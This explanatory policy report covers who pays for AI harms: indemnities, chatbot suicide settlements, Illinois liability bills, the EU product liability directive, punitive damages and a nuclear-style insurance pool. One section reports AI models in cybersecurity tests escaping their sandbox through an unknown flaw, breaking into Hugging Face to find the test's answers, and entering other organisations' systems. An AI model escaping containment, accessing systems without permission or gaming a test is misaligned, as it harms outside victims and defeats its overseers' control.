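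A copyright indemnity is in effect insurance sold with the model. The developer's expected cost grows with the number of customers it protects, so customers probably pay part of it through the price. Developers can offer this protection more cheaply than an insurer could, because they know what they trained on and can build filters against copying. They have been much less willing to indemnify customers against an agent that deletes their records or gives dangerous medical advice. Developers have a fair reason for caution, since those harms depend partly on how the customer uses the model, but the customer knows less than the developer about how the model was made.

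Larger customers can negotiate better terms. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic had about 250 customers that paid it $10 million or more, and companies of that size can ask for a higher limit or an indemnity that covers more than copyright. A small business such as a dentist's office has to accept the standard contract. As exclusions spread, uninsured losses will therefore tend to fall on small businesses, whose owners may not learn they aren't covered until they make a claim.

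### The chatbot suicide cases

Far less is public about payments to families who say chatbots contributed to a relative's suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product.

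In January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms, so it is not known how much the families received, how Character.AI and Google divided the cost, or whether any insurer paid. Google could cover almost any plausible sum from its own resources. Character.AI is much smaller, and a family suing it alone might have had to accept less.

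OpenAI faces similar lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued the company that August, and seven more cases followed in November, several of them over suicides. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and has argued that he broke its terms of use. No settlement in these cases appears to be public.

The Anthropic figures are available because the authors sued as a class. A judge must approve a class settlement and hear objections to it, so the sum, the fees and the number of claims become public. Families who sue individually can usually settle in private, and many prefer to. That secrecy leaves insurers with fewer records of past claims, which they use to set premiums, and Bloomberg Law lists the short history of AI losses among the reasons the risk is hard to insure. Developers deciding how much to spend on protecting teenagers also can't look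 up what another company paid to settle a similar case.

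## Two opposite liability rules: the Illinois shield bill and the EU directive

Families who sue chatbot companies have to persuade a court that existing law makes the developer responsible, but legislators can decide that question in advance. A 2026 bill in Illinois would have freed AI developers from paying for the worst disasters unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. A European Union directive does nearly the reverse by making software companies pay for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

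### The Illinois shield

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at the release.

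A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an act by the AI, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) lists the development of such a weapon as a critical harm in itself. Under the bill's text, though, a weapon that hurt few people and destroyed little would leave the developer's liability unchanged.

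Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A developer that carelessly skipped an obvious test would normally owe damages for negligence, but under SB 3444 it would owe nothing, provided the disaster was large enough and the developer hadn't promised the test in its published protocol.

The paperwork requirements were easy to meet. Developers could redact trade secrets, and they needed no new documents for a model they did not expect to be materially more capable or dangerous than one they had already evaluated. Large developers already had to publish similar documents under California and New York laws, so Illinois would have gained little in return for the liability shield.

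OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses, Tolomia reports. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, objected to a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework. SB 3444 would have stopped applying once overlapping federal rules existed. But avoiding a patchwork is only a reason to have a single standard, not a reason to make that standard low. A shield in one state would also add to the patchwork, because Ohio victims of the same disaster could probably still sue under Ohio law.

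A better argument for some limit on liability is that a developer facing unlimited damages for what a stranger does with its model may keep a useful model off the market, and insurers may be unable to cover the risk. US law limits the liability of nuclear reactor operators for similar reasons, but in return it requires the industry to fund compensation for victims, whereas SB 3444 required only documents from developers.

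Critics thought the standard far too weak. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that for highly dangerous activities the law typically ignores the state of mind of whoever caused the harm (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic also opposed the bill, which one of its lobbyists called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Secure AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to a Wired article quoted in *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The question, as the group described it, left out the bill's conditions, so support for SB 3444 itself might have been somewhat higher.

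The shield would have covered only developers, so a software company that built its product on a model could still have been sued. Liability caps in the developer's contract would have kept the company from recovering much from the developer, and few such companies could pay a billion-dollar claim. The result would have been the same as if the developer were judgment-proof, even though it had the money to pay. In the earlier example, a developer worth $500 billion expected to pay half of the expected harm from a $1 trillion disaster. The shield would have reduced that share to zero.

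### What Illinois passed instead

Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It aimed to prevent harm and did not change who compensates victims. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 15 days. It would also have barred them from using or releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Penalties would have been up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers and $50,000 for large chatbot providers.

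As introduced, SB 3261 required chatbot providers to plan for a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, and to report deaths and injuries. Only the Attorney General could sue for the penalties, so a bereaved family would have had to rely on ordinary law, as it does now. Munis describes a broader bill that would have made developers liable when a model caused these harms. A third bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Rachel Ventura, favored victims more directly by setting out product liability claims against developers for defective design and missing warnings.

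Neither company's preferred bill became law. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows no vote on the shield, which went back to the committee on assignments on May 22. SB 3261, which had to meet the same deadline, had not passed the Senate a week earlier, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

The legislature passed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic testified for it. Like New York, Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, only the Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up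 to $3 million per violation, and a late amendment confirmed that private citizens cannot sue under it.

Under the amendment, breaking SB 315 does not in itself entitle a victim to damages. It is not a liability shield, because victims can still bring existing claims for negligence or defective products. Developers in Illinois will pay for audits and fees, but the rules on who pays after a disaster are the same as before 2026.

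### The European directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law. Both impose strict liability, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

Under the new directive, software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they judge whether it is defective. A company remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply a necessary security update.

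Victims may be able to sue more than one company. If a start-up builds an app on a defective model, an injured user can sue the start-up, the model's developer or both, and each is liable for the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's European representative is liable too, and if there is neither, the warehouse company that ships the product may be. A business that substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's liability. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that puts it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

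The directive also helps injured people prove their case, which is often the hardest part of a case about AI. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

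Under the EU directive, a company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. A clause like the one in OpenAI's consumer terms, which has limited some users to $100 in damages, would have no effect on a claim under the directive. The directive also removes an option in the 1985 law that let countries cap a maker's total liability for injuries from one defect at €70 million or more.

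But the protection has large gaps. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost or corrupted data. Property used only for work doesn't count, nor does data used for work. If a faulty AI agent wipes a baker's laptop, the baker can claim for the family photographs but not for the accounts. Purely financial losses are also excluded, so the accounting client who lost $2 million in the earlier example would have to rely on contract or negligence law instead.

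It is also unclear how courts will treat a chatbot's bad advice. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are also information. An injured user would reply that the software that produced the answer was defective.

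Developers have another defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It is unlikely to help with well-known faults such as invented facts, but a developer whose model behaved in a way nobody had seen before would try it. Countries may remove this defence in some circumstances, so the same accident could be decided differently in neighbouring countries.

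Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025, but EU countries often miss such deadlines. A directive binds governments, not private companies, so someone injured in a country that is late would generally have to sue under the old national law, which may not cover software, or try to recover the loss from the government.

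### One service under both rules

Suppose a chatbot company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Every year, 100 incidents seriously injure one person each, at a cost of $2 million each. The total is $200 million a year, or $20 per subscriber.

Under full liability, this works like a tax of $1.67 a month, about 8% of the subscription price. With the 75% pass-through from the earlier competitive example, each subscriber pays about $1.25 more a month and the company's owners bear the rest, about $50 million a year. Each victim who can prove a claim receives $2 million. Under a shield, each victim would bear the $2 million loss, and the subscription would stay at $20.

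As written, SB 3444 would probably not have shielded the developer in most years like this one. If 99 people were hurt, the developer would remain liable for $198 million. If 100 were hurt, it might owe nothing, because SB 3444, unlike SB 3261, does not say that the injuries must come from a single event. Even then, the shield would apply only if each injury involved a weapon or an unsupervised act that would be a crime if a person did it.

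A single disaster is closer to the kind of harm the Illinois bill covers. Suppose that instead of the 100 incidents there is a 10% chance each year that the company's AI agents, acting on their own, attack hospital computers and seriously injure 1,000 people. At $2 million per injured person, the harm would be $2 billion, and the expected cost is again $200 million a year, or $20 per subscriber.

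| Who is harmed | SB 3444 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| One person, $2 million | Ordinary law applies, so the developer may owe damages | The developer owes damages if the product was defective |
| 1,000 people in a hospital attack, $2 billion | The developer owes nothing unless it acted intentionally or recklessly | The developer owes damages if the product was defective |
| One company, $2 million of lost business data | Ordinary law applies | The directive gives no claim |

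The rules also affect how many people get hurt. If the company could halve the risk of the hospital attack for $60 million a year, full liability would make the spending worthwhile, since it would save $100 million in expected damages. Under the shield it would save nothing in damages, though the company might still spend the money to protect its reputation, to satisfy a regulator, or because its managers think it right.

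### Customers and outsiders

The case for making the company pay depends on who the victims are. If all 100 are subscribers, each subscriber has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $2 million injury, an expected loss of $20 a year. If they know this and the company isn't liable, they will pay about $20 less for the service or move to a safer rival. The company then loses roughly what it would have paid in damages, so it has much the same reason to be careful.

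In practice, few people could estimate that risk, and only large customers can negotiate their terms. Full liability therefore gives subscribers something close to insurance, which they pay for in the subscription price.

If the 100 victims never subscribed, they have no price to negotiate. Subscribers then lose nothing by choosing the more dangerous service, and the company loses no sales by offering it. Each subscription costs other people $20 a year, which neither the buyer nor the seller pays. Someone who values the service at $250 a year would buy it for $240, even though its full cost to society is $260.

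The main weakness of SB 3444 is that it would have removed liability in the cases where customers' choices do least to replace it. An attack with a biological weapon or a large unsupervised cyberattack would mostly hurt people who had no dealings with the developer. The directive protects both customers and bystanders, but not businesses, which are the outsiders AI agents are known to have harmed in 2026.

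### When AI agents broke into other companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they inferred it might hold the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that one victim was a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

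Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic did not name the victims, and two of them had not noticed the intrusion, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

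Neither company is publicly known to have compensated anyone. OpenAI offered Hugging Face help with the investigation and access to its models for cyber defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked for full records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power for building defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July. A week later Delangue said the talks were going well and that he did not want to sue. His company has about 200 staff and lacks the resources for a long case against a leading AI developer, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian account of his CNN interview.

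Even if OpenAI agreed, the cost to its shareholders might be well below $100 million. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI earns a margin of about 70% on the computing it sells. If OpenAI valued the gift at its list prices, supplying it might cost about $30 million. The gift would also pay for defences that others could use, and might not cover Hugging Face's own losses.

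Forlini estimates that OpenAI's investigation used $4 million to $15 million of computing, though the company may have taken this from its existing research budget. Any extra cost would fall on shareholders, as with Anthropic's book settlement.

Neither SB 3444 nor the directive would have helped Hugging Face. The known damage was far below the Illinois threshold, so ordinary law would have applied. The directive gives companies no claim, and it generally exempts a maker that has not put the product on the market. One of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It is also unclear whether SB 3444 would have shielded the developer if an unreleased prototype had caused $1 billion of damage, because the bill's conditions concern documents published before or at a model's release.

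Hugging Face could still sue for negligence under ordinary American law. Some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment, which would support such a claim. OpenAI could answer that it had isolated the test and that nobody knew about the flaw. Forlini adds that the law is unclear on whether an agent counts as an extension of the company that runs it.

A lawsuit reported in September raises that point. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and want a court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit. Such an order would make future break-ins more expensive for OpenAI but would not compensate the victims of past ones.

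### Is product liability worth its cost?

The strongest academic case against rules like the directive comes from A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) argues that for many widely sold products the benefits of liability may not justify its cost. Companies already have reasons to be careful, because buyers avoid products with a bad safety record and regulators set standards. Health and other insurance already compensates many victims. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that for each dollar a victim receives through a lawsuit, the parties spend about another dollar on lawyers and administration.

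In the example, getting $200 million to victims would then cost $400 million, or $40 a subscriber. Subscribers who could buy accident insurance for less than $40 would be better off without liability, provided they understood the risk.

The ratio of legal costs to compensation varies a lot with the type of claim. In the Anthropic book settlement, the authors' lawyers and the administrators took about 8% of the fund, not counting what Anthropic spent on its own defence. That settlement covered half a million nearly identical claims, which are cheap to settle together. A dispute over whether a chatbot contributed to one person's death needs its own experts and evidence, so its legal costs would be closer to Polinsky and Shavell's estimate.

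John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the evidence came nowhere near justifying the removal of liability, and that Polinsky and Shavell had overlooked the value of letting injured people hold a wrongdoer to account. Polinsky and Shavell answered that their scepticism was still justified. Part of this disagreement is about values, so measuring accident rates would not resolve it.

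Polinsky and Shavell's argument has some force when a paying customer suffers a modest harm from a popular chatbot, because the customer can leave and warn others. It has much less force for outsiders, who have no business to take elsewhere. AI is also less thoroughly regulated than the industries they studied, such as cars and aircraft. New York's whole AI office has a budget of $10.4 million, and neither New York nor Illinois approves models before release the way aviation regulators approve aircraft. If AI regulation became that thorough, the case for liability on top of it would weaken.

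Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, give a more general test: identify the harm precisely, then the party best placed to prevent it. That party is clearly the developer when an agent escapes during the developer's own testing, but it may be the clinic when a clinic has set up a chatbot badly.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. He starts from the judgment-proof problem and adds that a sufficiently bad disaster might leave no working courts in which to sue. When an AI system causes a smaller accident through the same kind of failure, he would have the court add punitive damages for the larger disaster the developer had risked, even if the developer was not malicious or reckless.

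The earlier example of a developer worth $10 billion shows how this could work. Its model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion, but under strict liability the company expects to pay only $10 million. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident that does $10 million of damage. Because the chance of that accident is 10%, a court that wanted the developer to face the full $1 billion would set punitive damages at $10 billion, nearly all of which the company could pay.

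In that example, the developer refused to spend $8 million to halve the risk of disaster. If the precaution also halved the chance of the minor accident, the threat of punitive damages would make the precaution worth about $500 million to the company. Shareholders would probably pay most of an actual award, since it would concern a past event and many American states forbid insurance against punitive damages.

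The calculation relies on a probability that nobody can measure. If one expert put the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 0.001%, the punitive damages would come to $100 billion on the first estimate and $100 million on the second. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and here they are 1,000 times as large. Weil's proposal has some support from an earlier case, from 1993, in which the court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's conduct could have done much more harm. But that award was $10 million, on damages of $19,000, and a court might hesitate to apply the same reasoning to an award that would bankrupt the defendant.

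The July break-ins are the kind of warning Weil has in mind, since Forlini points out that agents might next break into a bank or a hospital. But in practice his proposal works only if someone knows about the accident and sues. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, though the prospect of billions in damages might have changed its mind. Two of Anthropic's three victims found out only because Anthropic told them, and a company facing ruin over a minor break-in would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

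Mandatory reporting would help, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that American state laws may be ill-equipped for events like the Hugging Face break-in, and that the European duty to report also has important limits. It illustrates the danger of underreporting with two other incidents from 2026, one in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software code, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

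## The US nuclear accident scheme as a model for AI disasters

The Illinois shield bill would have freed developers from paying for many large disasters without naming anyone else to pay. US law also limits what nuclear power companies owe after an accident, but it makes the whole industry share the cost up to that limit. Several researchers want to adapt this scheme for AI.

### Why Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act

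In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run nuclear reactors, but a severe accident could cost far more than insurers would cover. Victims might also sue the companies that designed and supplied the reactor. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), the law was meant to ensure that there was money for victims and to remove the threat of enormous claims, which was keeping companies out of the industry.

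Under the original Act, a reactor's owner bought $60 million of insurance, the most it could get, and the federal government promised to pay the next $500 million. The industry was not liable for damage above the combined $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise to pay with payments from the industry. If an accident cost more than one site's insurance covered, the owner of every large reactor would owe up to $5 million per reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in 1982, these payments could total $400 million. Together with $160 million of insurance, they covered the whole $560 million, so the government's promise was no longer needed for large reactors. Congress has since raised the maximum payment several times, and in 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065.

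The Act also simplifies claims. Victims can claim from the reactor's owner even if a supplier caused the accident, and the same money covers the supplier's liability. After a severe release of radiation, the owner loses most of its legal defences. Victims then have to prove only their injury or damage, that the radiation caused it, and what it cost.

### The layers of money

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts.

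| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Insurers, in return for the owner's yearly premiums | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of the 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Costs above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides should pay, or the victims | No limit |

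A retrospective premium is an insurance payment that members of a pool owe only after an accident. Reactor owners all owe the same amount per reactor, whether or not they were involved in the accident. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.2 billion before the surcharge.

No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate the whole industry would pay about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting the full premium would take more than six years. The limit protects the owners' finances. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that the companies they studied could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor per year.

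Above the limit, the Act commits Congress to consider further help but doesn't specify where the money would come from. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of what the worst accident at various US plants would cost outside the plant, which ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion. The most expensive would leave about $40 billion uncovered. The Congressional Research Service notes that damages to the public from Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster have exceeded $90 billion, while the limit for a similar American accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

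### Who has paid so far

American reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium. They have paid only for the first layer of insurance, which cost an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the premium adds roughly a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

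Electricity customers pay much of this cost where a state regulator sets prices, because the regulator normally lets power companies recover their reasonable costs. In states with competitive power markets, the price usually depends on the cost of the last plant needed to meet demand, often a gas plant. A nuclear owner there can't simply add its premium to the price, so its shareholders bear more of the cost.

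The scheme's largest test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC says insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, which Arceneaux and colleagues divide into $42 million for claimants and $29 million for expenses. That is 69 cents of expenses for every dollar of compensation, even though the Act is meant to make claims simpler.

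Cleaning up the plant itself cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times as much. Price-Anderson doesn't cover the plant owner's property, and the company's insurance was far too small. *Greater Commitment Needed to Solve Continuing Problems at Three Mile Island*, a 1981 report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, described the owner, General Public Utilities, as on the brink of insolvency, with $600 million of the cleanup unfunded.

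Customers helped keep the company going. The GAO's *Financial and Operational Problems at Three Mile Island* reports that by 1981 they had paid $202 million more than they would have without the accident, because the company had to buy replacement power. In January 1982 Pennsylvania's regulator approved new rates that GAO expected to improve the finances of two of the group's companies significantly. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Penn. Regulators Upheld on Nuclear Decommissioning Costs* (1995) reports that in 1995 the state's highest court let one of them charge customers about $8.3 million a year towards dismantling the ruined reactor. After the accident, the NRC began requiring reactor owners to insure their own sites, now for at least $1.06 billion.

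### The hidden subsidy

A liability limit saves reactor owners the cost of insuring against damage above it. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident costing $116.3 billion. The scheme would cover $16.3 billion, leaving $100 billion to victims or taxpayers. The hidden subsidy is the expected value of that gap, or $100,000 a year. If the chance were one in 10,000, the subsidy would be $10 million a year. Its size depends on the probability of an accident that has never happened in the United States.

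Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used insurance prices to infer the probability that an accident would cost more than the legal limit on liability. They assumed that small accidents are common and very expensive ones are rare. They fitted a cost curve of this shape to the premium for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then calculated the subsidy from the part of the curve above the limit.

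But they misread the insurance policy, as Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) pointed out in a comment on the article. Dubin and Rothwell thought it covered only accidents that cost less than $160 million in total, when it actually covered the first $160 million of any accident. The correct relationship is:

expected payout = expected cost of accidents below $160 million + ($160 million × chance of a larger accident)

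The expected payout was $280,000 per reactor per year. The misreading leaves out the last term, so it implies more frequent accidents for the same premium. Correcting it cut the estimates by a factor of four to ten.

In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, instead started from engineering studies of how a reactor might fail and how many people would be hurt. It then valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million.

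| Estimate | Hidden subsidy per reactor per year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million before 1982, $22 million after 1988 | Insurance premiums |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* | $13.3 million before the 1988 changes, $2.3 million after | The same premiums, with the policy read correctly |
| Congressional Budget Office | about $0.6 million | Engineering studies of accidents |

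The estimates also use different limits, about $7 billion after 1988 for the first two and $10 billion for the third. A higher limit means a smaller subsidy, which explains part of the gap. Most of the rest comes from different assumptions about very rare accidents. Heyes and Liston-Heyes reported similar calculations for a Canadian reactor, using ten combinations of probability and damage, all within the range of expert opinion. The subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year.

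Anthony Heyes later wrote in the magazine *Regulation* (2002) that both sets of premium-based estimates, including his own, were "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that insurers know the true risk, but Heyes thought they knew no more than anyone else. He guessed the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, whereas his own corrected estimate works out at only about 0.03 cents. The engineering approach, by contrast, can leave out failures that nobody thought to study.

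These figures also measure the subsidy by comparison with an owner that could pay for any accident, which no real owner could do. Rothwell, quoted in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, later argued that the Act protects the public more than ordinary law would. Without it, a company's liability would in practice end at bankruptcy.

### Proposals for AI

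Cristian Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI agents, has done the most to adapt the nuclear scheme for AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes strict liability for frontier developers whose AI causes a catastrophe, or easily could have. Liability would also be exclusive, meaning that only the developer would owe damages, so insurers would not have to cover the same disaster through many companies. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance.

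Trout argues for a liability limit because bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay, and the law can improve on this by setting a higher limit and requiring insurance. Trout doubts that a limit far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it mainly to make them cut back their activity. Compulsory insurance would also make developers pay for the risk every year, rather than leaving it as a vague future threat. This matters because the developers who push ahead fastest may be those who most underestimate the danger.

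Some disasters would be too large for any insurer to cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover them and charge developers a fee for each large training run. In the earlier example of a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the fair fee would be $1 billion, which is 100 times the $10 million that the developer, worth $10 billion, expected to pay in damages.

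Trout criticises the fees that the government once charged reactor owners for its promise to pay. The government multiplied a reactor's maximum power by a fixed amount, so running the reactor more safely did not lower the fee. For AI, Trout would base the fee on experts' estimates of the risk, collected through a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if experts predict that 10% of the group will choose "one in a thousand" and 30% do, those who chose it earn the bonus. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too.

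Developers would take part in the survey, although they would benefit from low estimates. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, but developers might then exaggerate the risk to raise their rivals' fees. The survey would also have to ask about each developer separately, because a fee based only on the computing power used in training would repeat the flaw in the nuclear fees. Like Weil's punitive damages, the fee would depend on a probability that nobody can measure.

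Unlike the token tax, Trout's fee would pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to fund, and the government would add more when several developers supported the same project. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing.

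Like other fixed costs, the fee would fall mostly on shareholders at first, but a large fee could eventually lead to fewer training runs and higher prices.

More recently, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggested that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, with the government covering losses above what private insurance and the mutual could pay. If a disaster bankrupted the developer at fault, the rest of the industry could share what that developer still owed. The paper calls this discussion preliminary and does not specify how much private insurers, the mutual and the government would each cover. Its co-authors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim.

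### A $100 billion disaster

Suppose six frontier developers join a scheme modelled on Price-Anderson. The one at fault has $500 million of insurance, and all six then owe up to $5 billion each, so the scheme provides at most $30.5 billion. If the disaster costs $100 billion, victims or taxpayers must bear the remaining $69.5 billion. Covering that would cost the government about $500 per American household, and without government money victims would recover about 30 cents on the dollar. Collecting the developers' share would take more than six years at the pace the nuclear scheme allows.

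Whether the scheme helps victims depends on what the developer could have paid without it. If the developer at fault was worth $10 billion, the pool would roughly triple what victims receive. If it was worth $50 billion and kept that value after the disaster, victims could recover up to $50 billion under ordinary liability, so a $30.5 billion limit would leave them worse off. The largest AI companies are worth far more than that, so a low limit would mainly protect their shareholders.

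The plan to share only unpaid damages avoids this problem. The developer worth $50 billion would pay everything it had, and the other five would then contribute up to $5 billion each. Including the insurance, victims would receive $75.5 billion. But the developer would go bankrupt, which is what Congress wanted to spare reactor owners in 1957.

### How AI developers differ from reactor owners

The nuclear pool has 95 reactors, so it shrinks by about 1% if one closes. An AI pool might have six companies, and it would lose a sixth of its money if one failed. The developer at fault for an accident is the one most likely to fail. In the example, losing that developer's $5 billion would leave the pool with $25.5 billion.

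The remaining developers might be in trouble at the same time. People still need electricity after a nuclear accident, and regulators could raise prices to keep General Public Utilities solvent. After an AI disaster, customers might abandon every developer, or the government might shut down similar models. Developers have no regulated rates, so their shareholders would pay the premium, as Anthropic's shareholders paid for the book settlement. To make sure the money is available, a law could require each developer to set aside its $5 billion in advance. That would be easy for Anthropic, given its cash reserves, but could keep smaller companies out of the market.

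Harm is also harder to trace to an AI model than to a reactor. A radiation leak has a known location and can be measured with instruments, whereas a terrorist might have used two chatbots, an open model that strangers had modified, and a textbook. Strict liability would not solve this, because victims would still have to show which developer's model caused the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" that insurance should cover. Developers outside the United States could refuse to join the pool, but American reactors have to be run from within the country.

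Uncertainty about the size of the risk makes a limit harder to set. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear by comparison. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct, health-related losses in the United States. If AI helped someone start a pandemic on that scale, the $30.5 billion pool would cover 0.3% of the losses.

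Reactor owners also have more to lose from their own accidents than AI developers do. Three Mile Island's owner lost a reactor and faced a cleanup bill of nearly $1 billion. The limit on claims from the public did nothing to reduce that bill. A developer whose model helps someone make a weapon may lose customers, but its data centres would still work.

### Would developers police one another?

Companies that share the cost of accidents have a reason to check on each other, but less reason to be careful themselves. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing the $100 billion disaster and could halve that chance. Under ordinary liability, doing so would save it $250 million a year in expected damages. With the capped pool, it would save only $25 million, and the other five developers would save $125 million between them.

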